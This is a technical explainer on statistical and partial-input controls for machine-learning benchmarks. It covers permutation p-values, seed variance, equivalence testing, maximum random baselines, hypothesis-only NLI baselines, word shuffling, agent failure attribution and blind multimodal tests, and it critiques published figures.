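If it made no difference which photograph went with which question, the real arrangement would be like any random one, and its score would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the *n* + 1 scores from the real arrangement and *n* shuffles (ignoring ties). It would come first with probability 1/(*n* + 1). With 20 shuffles, the *p*-value can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, even if the real score is 71% and every shuffled score is below 30%. A *p*-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 shuffles.

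Many researchers calculate *b*/*n* instead, which can give an impossible *p*-value of zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that using *b*/*n* raises the false-alarm rate. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, a result counts as significant whenever *b* is 0 or 1. When there is no effect, this happens 2 times in 21, so the false-alarm rate is 9.5% rather than 5%.

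A *p*-value at its minimum does not measure the size of the gap. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026), which analyses quarterly records of companies' actions, the real score was 0.658 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The paper used several shuffling methods, and none of the 400 shuffled scores from each method reached the real score, so *p* was at its minimum of 1/401, or 0.0025, for every method. The mean and spread of the shuffled scores are more informative, and for one method they were 0.501 and 0.033.

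The shuffle also has to break the link it is meant to test. When the same study shifted each action in time by one quarter, the score stayed between 0.627 and 0.675, whereas shifts of five to eight quarters lowered it to about 0.5. A test that includes many short shifts would understate the effect.

Permutation tests can also involve retraining. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes a test that permutes the labels to check whether a classifier has found a real connection between inputs and labels. Scores on shuffled labels vary around chance. In *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed below 0.56 on balanced two-way tasks, so a score of 0.55 from a probe fitted to the real labels would have been weak evidence of such a connection.

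The same formula works with *n* draws of random noise in place of shuffles, but the conclusion is narrower. A low *p*-value then shows only that the model scores higher with real images than with that kind of noise, possibly because the noise disrupts the model.

### Varying the draws and the training seeds

Software generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and a single seed can produce an unrepresentative control. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) studied the effect of disabling selected attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Its control disabled randomly chosen heads instead. For the model Pythia 1B, the control figure was 36.05% with the original seed, but eight more seeds averaged 8%. For OLMo 1B, the original seed gave the median result, and the standard deviation was only 0.4 points. One seed would have been enough for OLMo 1B, but more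 were needed to establish that.

Repeating a test on the same random draw doesn't show how much the score varies between draws. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) counted how many of 120 tasks a search program solved from randomly drawn starting points. The standard deviation was 0.19 tasks across four repetitions from one draw and 2.24 across three separate draws, so an error bar from the single draw would have been more than ten times too small.

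Training adds its own randomness through the initial weights and the order of the examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing only the training seed produced variation roughly twice as large as the error bar usually quoted. So when a control is retrained, a gap between one model trained on EEG and one trained on noise could come from the seeds.

Suppose an experimenter trains *S* models with different seeds and tests each of them on the same *D* noise draws. The variance of the average control score is

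σ²_seed/*S* + σ²_draw/*D* + σ²_rest/(*SD*)

where σ_seed is the standard deviation between training runs, σ_draw is the standard deviation between draws, and σ_rest covers the remaining variation. If these are 2, 1 and 1 points, 25 tests could be divided up in three ways:

| Models | Draws | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25 | 2.02 points |
| 25 | 1 | 1.10 points |
| 5 | 5 | 1.02 points |

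Adding draws can't bring the error below 2 points if there is only one model, and adding models can't bring it below 1 point if there is only one draw. The balanced design has the lowest error in this example and needs only five training runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses a fuller design of this kind, with 30 training seeds, to separate the effects of seeds, test maps and repeated evaluations. If the claim is about one finished model, the training seed doesn't matter, so the experimenter only needs to vary the draws.

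Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, shuffled the frames of test videos with three seeds and treated differences below about 2.5 points, twice the largest standard deviation, as noise. This threshold is sensible, but three shuffles give only a rough estimate of the spread, and a permutation test on them cannot give a *p*-value below 1/4.

### When the gap is close to zero

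Suppose another control on the photograph benchmark cuts each picture into squares and jumbles them. The model scores 70%, one point below its real score. It answers 90 questions correctly only when the pictures are intact and 80 only when they are jumbled. The paired standard error is 1.30 points, and the 95% interval for the drop runs from −1.6 to 3.6 points. The interval includes zero, so the drop isn't statistically significant.

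These data are also consistent with a drop of 3 points, so they don't show that jumbling has no effect. With few enough questions, almost any drop would fail to reach significance. Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests* that an experiment can't show that an effect is exactly zero, but can rule out effects large enough to matter.

To test whether the real and control scores are equivalent, the experimenter chooses an equivalence margin *m*, the largest difference they would consider negligible. They then run two one-sided tests to check that the difference is below *m* and above −*m*. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −*m* and *m*. In the jumbling example, this interval runs from −1.1 to 3.1 points, which supports equivalence within 5 points but not within 2.

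A study can plan for this. If the true difference is zero, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is approximately

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *d*/*m*²

where *d* is the share of questions that the model gets right in exactly one of the two conditions. With *d* = 0.17 and a margin of 2 points, the answer is about 3,640 questions. Halving the margin quadruples it.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, discusses a similar case in which two compressed versions of a model scored 0.58 points apart but disagreed on 17.66% of questions. Singh calculates that a 2-point margin requires 2,730 questions, but the calculation uses 0.842, which suits a single one-sided test, instead of 1.282. When both one-sided tests are used, 2,730 questions give about a 60% chance of success, and the 80% target requires roughly 3,780. The evaluation had 1,000. None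 of the 16 published claims Singh examined that a compressed model matched its original stated a numerical margin in advance.

Experimenters have to set the margin first because whether two scores count as equivalent can depend on it. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), 5 of 10 pairs of language models were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on the loss (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text), and all 10 were equivalent with a margin of 0.03. Experimenters who have no principled margin can report the smallest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" because they rule out larger effects but don't show that smaller ones are negligible.

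Large samples create the opposite problem, where a statistically significant drop may be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on English and Korean puzzles and found statistically significant differences for four models, all within its 10-point margin. The largest difference, 4.8 points, would still be hard to dismiss on a leaderboard where neighbouring models are 2 points apart.

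### The best of many prompts

All of these comparisons overstate a model's performance if the experimenter tries many prompts and reports only the best. Accuracy can vary a lot with a prompt's wording or examples, so researchers often search for a prompt that works well. On a small test set, some prompts will score above chance by luck.

In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) propose comparing the best of *t* prompts with the best of *t* random guessers. They call the best guesser's expected accuracy the maximum random baseline. Let *F*(*k*) be the binomial probability that one guesser gets *k* or fewer of *n* questions right. All *t* independent guessers get *k* or fewer right with probability *F*(*k*)^*t*, so the best gets exactly *k* right with probability *F*(*k*)^*t* − *F*(*k* − 1)^*t*. The baseline is the sum of *k* times this probability over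 all *k*, divided by *n*.

If the best of ten prompts scores 57% on 100 yes/no questions, it beats the usual 50% baseline but falls just below the maximum random baseline of about 57.5%, which is the expected best score of ten random guessers. A single guesser would score 57% or more only about 10% of the time, but the best of ten would do so about 64% of the time. The best prompt would have to score at least 64% for the best of ten guessers to match it less than 5% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the maximum random baseline would stay below 57.5% even with 10,000 prompts.

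Yauney and Mimno tested six language models on 16 tasks with up to 200 questions each, generally choosing the best of 200 prompts. The best prompt beat the standard baseline in 255 of 288 experiments, but 56 of those 255 (22%) failed to beat the maximum random baseline. The share that failed was much smaller in published results where researchers had tried only ten prompts and the models performed well. In one such set of results, on the BIG-bench Hard tasks, 3.3% of those that beat the standard baseline failed to beat the maximum random baseline.

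The baseline treats the guessers as independent, but prompts given to the same model often produce similar answers, so ten prompts may offer fewer than ten separate chances to get lucky. It also assumes uniform guessing, so it doesn't account for a prompt that makes the model favour the most common answer. An experimenter can avoid the correction by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it once on another. If that isn't possible, the experimenter should run the same prompt search on the control as on the real input. Comparing the best of 200 prompts on real photographs with a single prompt on noise would produce a gap even if the pictures had no effect on the model's answers.

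## Text benchmarks with parts withheld or words shuffled

Researchers developed many of these controls on natural language inference, where each example has a premise, a hypothesis and one of three labels. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so its label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so its label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" can't be true of the same scene, so its label is contradiction.

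The label describes how the two sentences relate, so a model should need both. A partial-input baseline checks whether it does. Feng and colleagues describe this retrained control in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

### Labelling a hypothesis without its premise

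Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the words and pairs of adjacent words in each hypothesis, without the premise. On SNLI it labelled 67.0% correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On the two MNLI test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

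The shortcuts came from how people wrote the data. Crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. To contradict a photo caption about an activity, they often wrote that the person was sleeping or that nobody was there. For a neutral hypothesis they tended to add a reason or an adjective, and for an entailed one they replaced "dog" with "animal". Length also helped predict the label. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailed. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. The example about the two dogs comes from the SNLI guidelines, and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment.

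Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same control on ten datasets with a neural network. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. To find the words responsible, they calculated what share of each word's occurrences came with each label. "Nobody" occurred 52 times in the SNLI hypotheses they counted, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions.

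Other datasets had different shortcuts. FN+ was built by automatically replacing words with supposed paraphrases, and a bad paraphrase often left an ungrammatical sentence. In a sample of hypotheses the network labelled correctly, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with only 20% of those not entailed. On SPR, the network scored 86.6% without access to the premises, beating the best published result of 80.6%, which came from a model that had them. Part of that success came from general knowledge, since "Experts were sentient" is probably true and "The campaign was sentient" is probably false, whatever the premise.

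Gururangan and colleagues also used their classifier to divide the test sets into "easy" examples, which it got right without the premise, and "hard" examples, which it got wrong. The best full-input model they tested scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They took this as a sign that such models rely heavily on shortcuts. The gap is some evidence of that, but the hard examples may be harder for other reasons, such as ambiguous wording, and 72.7% is about twice the score from always guessing the most common label.

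Deleting the easy examples from a dataset can create new clues to the label. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if an experimenter removes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

Hypotheses written by language models have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on three datasets of such hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one of these datasets did much better on the others than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share some writing patterns.

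### Reading comprehension without the question or the passage

A reading-comprehension benchmark gives a model a passage and a question about it. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, removed the information in either the question or the passage and retrained the model. They removed the question's information by pairing each passage with a random question, and the passage's information by randomising the passage. Where the model had to choose its answer from the passage, they scattered the candidate answers through gibberish.

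| Benchmark | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1, a measure of word overlap) | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |

In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 sentences from a story and the question is the next sentence with a word missing. The model that filled in verbs did better without the story. In principle, the story can't have made the right verb less predictable, so the extra text probably made the task harder for this model to learn. A small gap between real and control scores can therefore come from a weak full-input model as well as from a strong shortcut. A different, better model filled in missing names, and it scored 24 points higher with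 the story than without it.

CNN and Who-did-What both ask for a missing name, but CNN replaces the names with anonymous markers so that a model can't use what it has memorised about particular people. Kaushik and Lipton judged CNN the more carefully designed of the two. A model given only the passage gets a lower raw score on CNN, which seems to support this, but CNN passages have 26 candidate names on average, while Who-did-What questions have only 3.5. Random guessing would score roughly 4% on CNN and 29% on Who-did-What. After correcting for chance, the passage-only scores are about 36% for CNN and 33% for Who-did-What, so these scores no longer favour CNN.

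The reassuring SQuAD scores come from one model and one way of building the control. Elazar and colleagues later reported 98.5% for a question-only model on SQuAD2.0. The two results are not directly comparable, because SQuAD2.0 adds questions the passage can't answer and the later model was much more heavily pretrained. But they differ too much for the earlier result to settle whether SQuAD questions require the passage.

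### Shuffling the words

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested three pretrained language models on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks. For each model, they kept only examples it had answered correctly, split equally between the two possible answers. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example at test time. Accuracy before shuffling was therefore 100%, and guessing would give 50%.

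| Task | Accuracy after shuffling |
| --- | --- |
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7% |
| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | 75.7% |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.2% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 83.9% |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0% |
| Does a text answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.4% |

The grammar task works as a positive control. Models lost accuracy on it when the words were shuffled, so the shuffling was strong enough to affect a task that depends on word order. They scored 50.7% because they called most of the shuffled sentences unacceptable, which was the expected answer for the half that were unacceptable before shuffling, and not because they were guessing.

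On the other tasks, the words alone are often enough to guess the answer. A review containing "thrilling" is probably positive wherever the word appears, and a person could make the same guess. The high scores are therefore better evidence of what these tasks require than of what the models can do.

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) trained models on ordinary sentences and tested them on shuffled ones. They made 100 shuffled versions of each example, reordering both the premise and the hypothesis so that no word kept its position. RoBERTa-large scored 90.6% on an unshuffled MNLI test set, and for 98.7% of the examples it gave the right label to at least one of the 100 shuffled versions.

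That figure counts an example as a success if at least one of its 100 shuffled versions was labelled correctly, so it is not an accuracy. It is much less surprising than it looks, because a program guessing uniformly among three labels would be right at least once in 100 attempts with probability 1 − (2/3)^100, which is practically 1. A more useful result is that when RoBERTa had labelled the original correctly, it also labelled 70.7% of the shuffled versions correctly. Together with its results on the other examples, this implies an accuracy of about 67% on shuffled text, which is roughly 24 points lower than with the original word order but still about twice what guessing would give.

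Sinha and colleagues also asked two experts to label 200 shuffled pairs, all of which RoBERTa had labelled correctly. The experts got 58.1% and 37.8% right. Because the researchers picked only pairs that RoBERTa got right, these scores are little evidence of whether the experts or the model are better at reading shuffled sentences. A fair comparison would have required shuffled versions drawn at random.

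A high score on shuffled text doesn't show that a model ignores word order in normal text. Ordinary training includes no shuffled sentences, so it doesn't train the model to reject them. Sinha and colleagues retrained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about one shuffled copy of each training example. The share of MNLI examples with at least one shuffled copy that the model labelled correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on ordinary sentences went from 90.5% to 90.8%. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) also made models more sensitive to word order by training them to mark shuffled text as invalid.

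A more direct test reorders words so that the meaning changes but the sentence stays grammatical. Pham and colleagues approximated this by swapping two random nouns. On the duplicate-question task, the models kept 86.9% of their original answers. Some of those answers should have changed, but others may still have been right, because a swap doesn't always change whether two questions are duplicates. Without new labels for the swapped sentences, there is no way to tell how many of the kept answers were wrong.

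### Answering from the options alone

When researchers give today's language models only the answer options of a multiple-choice test, they usually prompt an already trained model instead of training a new one. The score then depends on the model's general knowledge as well as on patterns in the benchmark.

GPT-5 scored 55.7% on the ARC science questions in 2025 when it saw only the answer options. With four options per question, that is equivalent to knowing about 41% of the answers and guessing the rest. If the options are evaporation, condensation, rainfall and photosynthesis, the question could be which process plants use to make food, or which process is not part of the water cycle. The answer is photosynthesis in both cases, so a model can get it right by knowing some science, which is quite different from having learned that "nobody" signals a contradiction.

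To find shortcuts specific to the benchmark, an experimenter must also train a model on the options, as Brown and colleagues did with the questions in VSI-Bench.

### Naming the step where an agent failed

Similar shortcuts have turned up in benchmarks for agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks, often with tools such as a database. In failure-attribution benchmarks, a second model, the judge, receives the log of a failed run and must name the step that caused the failure.

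In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents handling simulated airline and retail customers. Always naming the last step, without reading anything, beat their own method, which used the agent's internal activations.

| Agent and task | Always the last step | Activation-based method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B, airline | 67% | 31% |
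| Llama 8B, airline | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 8B, retail | 96% | 12% |

The rule works because the labels usually place the failure at the end of the run. Most of these agents gave up while the goal was still reachable, so no single step had made failure unavoidable. By convention, the label then marks the point where the agent gave up. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs of the 8B agent to look for an action after which the correct steps could no longer reach the goal. They found one in only 66 runs (11.1%). When they scored only failures with such a step, the position rules fell to near chance.

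A judge can therefore score badly because it uses a different definition of the "decisive" step. A language-model judge scored 41% on the 8B airline runs. When the researchers instructed it to count giving up as the decisive step, it scored 85%, still slightly below the last-step rule.

Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting a simple baseline from a method's accuracy. The baseline is the accuracy of the best of three rules, which always name the first, middle or last step. They choose the best rule on half of the runs and score it on the other half. Some methods still have an advantage after this correction. On one part of an older benchmark, Who&When, always naming the first step scores 15.9%, while published methods range from 12.5% to 51.6%.

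A step's position is one possible shortcut. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined Who&When Pro, whose makers created failures by instructing an agent to make an error at a chosen step. A rule that picked either the final or the second-to-last step, whichever suited the agent system, was right on 51.4% of 6,257 text-based runs. Its accuracy was 78.8% for MathChat but 0.6% for ALFAgent.

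ALFAgent would pass a position test, but its labels were even easier to predict. In 310 of its 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the step with the inserted error, so always choosing the last step with any reasoning was 99.7% accurate. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, scored 58.8%.

### Shortcuts that no single part reveals

The position rule missed ALFAgent's shortcut because it looked in the wrong place. Feng and colleagues constructed a dataset in which no partial-input baseline could find the shortcut, however good the model. They added one code word to each SNLI premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and chose the pair according to the label:

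| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column. If the nine pairs are equally common, seeing only A or only B leaves all three labels equally likely, but seeing both determines the label.

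A hypothesis-only model could still use the ordinary SNLI shortcuts here, but the code words wouldn't help it. Feng and colleagues also describe a version in which the training and test sets both consist of just the nine pairs of code words. A model can score 100% on this version without understanding a sentence, but it can't beat chance if it is given only one word of each pair.

On the real SNLI data, Feng and colleagues' hypothesis-only model reached 70.10% accuracy. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, and using the full premise raised it to 88.28%, so that one noun accounts for about a quarter of the 18-point gain. In one example, the premise describes a boy smiling at a camera and the hypothesis is that the boy is crying. The hypothesis-only model wrongly chose entailment, but the model that was also given the word "camera" chose contradiction. A camera doesn't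 contradict crying, but the training set contained similar pairs, with a child smiling at the camera in the premise and a child crying in the hypothesis.

The claim that the noun let the model solve 15% of the "hard" examples corresponds to the 4.5-point gain divided by the 29.9% that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. The 15% is therefore a net figure, and the model may have solved more of the hard examples while getting some easy ones wrong. Such gains can be legitimate. If the last noun is "beach" and the hypothesis places the scene in an office, the noun is evidence of a contradiction.

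Word overlap is a simpler shortcut that requires both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed SNLI hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of those not entailed. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) cites a count of 2,158 entailed and 261 non-entailed training pairs with this kind of overlap. Always answering "entailment" for those pairs would be right 89% of the time. Deleting words from a sentence often leaves something that follows from it, but the shortcut fails when the deleted word is "not" or when the same words appear in a different order.

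This also limits what dataset designers can achieve by filtering. SWAG, a benchmark about choosing a plausible continuation, uses wrong answers selected to fool a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger model given the full input, later solved the benchmark easily. Feng and colleagues warn that such filtering can produce data just difficult enough to fool the classifiers used as filters.

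### Whether a full-input model takes the shortcut

Conversely, a successful partial-input baseline can make a full-input model look worse than it is. Srikanth and Rudinger compare training such a baseline to teaching a person from examples with the relevant context removed. That person would have to learn shortcuts, but someone given the complete examples might learn the task properly.

Their edited premises supported this for most kinds of label change. The full-input model was right on 90% of the SNLI examples that they had changed from contradiction to entailment. It was right on only 42% of those changed from neutral to entailment, but there were just 50 of these, so the 95% interval runs from about 28% to 56%. Accuracy in every other group was at least 76%, well above the top of that range. The paper's summary that accuracy was consistently above 70% does not hold for the neutral-to-entailment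 group.

Srikanth and Rudinger also checked whether their edits had introduced new word-level clues. A simple model that used only short word sequences from both sentences scored 16% on the edited SNLI examples. The score is low partly because they had favoured examples that this model or the hypothesis-only model originally got right, and then changed the correct answer.

Elazar and colleagues used random premises instead of edited ones, which takes less work but works only if unrelated sentences have a predictable label. They excluded SNLI because only 70% of the random pairs they checked were neutral. SNLI's sentences come from photo captions, and annotators assume that both sentences describe the same scene, so a random premise about a man at a chalkboard contradicts a hypothesis about a person walking on rough ground.

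Elazar and colleagues found that a model's reliance on the hypothesis in MNLI could change without a drop in its benchmark score. T5-large changed its answer for 71.5% of the swapped premises. Adding swapped pairs labelled "neutral" to its training data raised this to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. Examples in the prompt had the reverse effect on GPT-3. The rate fell from 92.9% with no examples to 62.0% with three examples of each label, even though its accuracy improved. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised parts of the benchmark, but they didn't test this.

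The ALFAgent runs provide a more recent comparison between models that had trained on a shortcut and models that hadn't. The original runs had no reasoning after each inserted error. Xu and Gao left the errors in place and filled in the missing reasoning, through the final step, with plausible text about the task. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. Xu and Gao had also fine-tuned two smaller models on the ALFAgent labels, with two training seeds each. These had scored at least 99.7% on the original runs but lost between 31 and 99 points on the edited ones.

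The added text explains little of that loss, since it lowered one of the smaller models' scores by only 4.5 points before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models had learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped. Yet when the reasoning continued to the final step, they moved at most 8.4% of their answers to that step and mostly named other steps after the error. Xu and Gao would have missed most of this dependence if they had counted only the answers that moved to the final step.

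## Images and audio removed or replaced

In visual question answering, a model answers questions about pictures. Researchers have tested such benchmarks without the pictures for more than a decade. Brown and colleagues trace the practice to VQA, a 2015 dataset whose creators reported scores for models given only the questions. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues released VQA v2, which pairs each question with two pictures that have different answers. A model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong. In a later revision, VQA-CP, the common answers differ between the training and test sets, which penalises a model that has only learned which answers are common in training.

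Most blind tests of today's multimodal models are test-time controls that simply leave out the picture.

### How much accuracy remains without images

In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues ran this test on four leading models: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. Three of the six benchmarks covered general subjects, and three covered medicine and microscopy. The team still told the models to answer from the image and didn't mention that it was missing. The mirage score, which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, averaged 70–80% across the models. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top.

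Chance accounts for part of this, especially on the radiology benchmark, VQA-RAD, which consisted of yes/no questions in the version they used.

The paper also gives the number of correct blind answers for three of the models, which allows a correction for chance. The table shows the corrected results for MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each.

| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Chance-corrected |
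| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

The counts also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that the models' accuracy without images was in every case greater than the gain from adding them. Gemini-3-Pro scored 37.9% here without images and gained 39.9 points with them. On MicroVQA, the microscopy benchmark, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

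Gemini-3-Pro did best with images and worst without them. A refusal doesn't count as a correct answer, so a model that often refuses because the image is missing can have a low mirage score even if its guesses would often be right.

Asadi and colleagues took the name from a related behaviour, in which models describe images that don't exist. They wrote 200 questions about imaginary pictures, and the models confidently described the pictures more than 60% of the time on average. When asked what tissue a nonexistent slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The mirage rate is how often a model invents an image in this way, whether or not its answer would be right.

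### What a model can learn from the questions

Asadi and colleagues also ran a retrained control on ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion weights on 100,000 of the public training questions, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat all the multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The language model was about nine months older than the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

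The result shows that the text of ReXVQA questions predicts many of the answers. The small model is hard to compare fairly with radiologists because it was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and could learn, for example, which findings tend to be the right answer. The result doesn't show that the multimodal models used the same patterns.

Many benchmarks have no training set, so in their audit Brown and colleagues train on some groups of test questions and score the held-out group. Besides the language-model version described earlier, they built a faster one with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The forest uses features such as which object a question mentions and how large that kind of object usually is in the training answers.

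| Benchmark | Reference score | Questions grouped at random | Same scene or image kept together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CV-Bench | 41.8% (uniform chance) | 56.1% | 55.7% |
| VSI-Bench | 34.0% (commonest answer for each question type) | 43.0% | 38.8% |

On both benchmarks, the random forest found patterns that predict answers without any visual input. In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, for example, books were closer in 60 of 64 cases and a bookcase was closer in none of 42. The gains of 14.3 and 9.0 points aren't directly comparable because the two reference scores are different kinds of baseline.

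The audit's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8% when Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in the same group. VSI-Bench has many questions about each scene, and random grouping puts some of them in the training groups and others in the test group. An answer in training can then give away part of an answer in the test. For example, the order in which a chair, a lamp and a sofa first appear in a video partly answers the same question about the chair, the lamp and a bed. Keeping each scene's questions together reduced the gain over the reference score from 9.0 points to 4.8, so nearly half of the gain had come from answers about the same scene, which a model being tested on the benchmark would never see. The remaining 4.8 points are better evidence of patterns that hold across scenes, such as typical object sizes.

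The leak mattered much less for the language-model version, whose gain from training fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

An audit can also show why a blind score is high. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, without the images. But training a text-only model on MMMU's own questions barely changed its score, from 34.2% to 33.6%, so GPT-4o's success probably came mostly from general knowledge.

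Learnable patterns in VSI-Bench can make a model look much better at vision than it is. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on 10,000 new questions made from the benchmark's templates. Its score with the videos rose from 36.7 to 57.1, but its score without them also rose, from 25.9 to 44.7, so the gap between the two grew by only 1.6 points.

Brown and colleagues then removed 54% of the questions, the ones easiest to guess from answer statistics. The trained model's gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average.

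### Telling a model to guess

The wording of the prompt can change a model's score without the images. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without the images, using two prompts. The first didn't mention the missing image, while the second said it had been removed and told the model to make its best guess and give a reason. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, it was lower in 23 categories, higher in 5 and the same in 2.

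They propose that a model behaving as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark, while a model told to guess reasons more cautiously from the text. This is plausible, but the second prompt changed several things at once. It revealed that the image was missing and asked for both a guess and a reason. It was also less like the benchmark's usual format, which could make memorised answers harder to recall. In a separate test, adding a benchmark's name to the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy.

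Benchmark designers often use guessing prompts to find questions that models can answer without the image. If other models behave like GPT-5.1, this method misses some of those questions. Asadi and colleagues' filter, B-Clean, therefore uses the prompt that doesn't mention the missing image.

Other blind tests work only if the prompt tells the model to guess. In *Are You Really Listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) gave text-only models questions about music. With the standard prompt, the models often declined to answer because they couldn't hear anything, but they answered when the prompt required a guess. Blind scores from different prompts are therefore hard to compare, especially if a study doesn't report refusals separately.

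### What a model does when it has the image

A model that can answer without an image might still use the image when it has one. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct:

1. Write four paraphrases of each question about an image.
2. Ask the model every version, with and without the image.
3. Label an answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it. Label it "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model said it couldn't see one or was unsure.
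4. Train a probe to predict the label from the model's internal representations while it has the image.

To make it harder for the probe to rely on the topic, they paired versions of the same question that had received different labels. On VQA-RAD, a linear probe trained on these pairs reached 75% for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. On MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, it reached only 57–58% for Qwen. A classifier that used only the words of the answers did worse in every case, but sometimes only slightly. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, it scored 66.7% and the probe 68.0%.

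Another probe, which used the difference between the model's representations with and without the image, reached up to 98%. However, the model's behaviour without the image also determines the labels, so this probe had more direct access to what it was predicting.

The "mirage-like" label is uncertain because it can apply even when a model has used the image. A model might guess that an unseen X-ray shows no fracture, then reach the same conclusion by examining the X-ray. Its two answers would count as mirage-like because they match.

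Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two different causes. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. To separate these, they measure how much a question's text helps the model predict the correct answer *a*:

log *p*(*a* | the question) − log *p*(*a* | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the text typically multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 3.3. On VQA-RAD, the average was −0.41, so the text typically lowered that probability by about a third. Mirage-like answers were still common on VQA-RAD, which suggests that something other than helpful text may be producing them.

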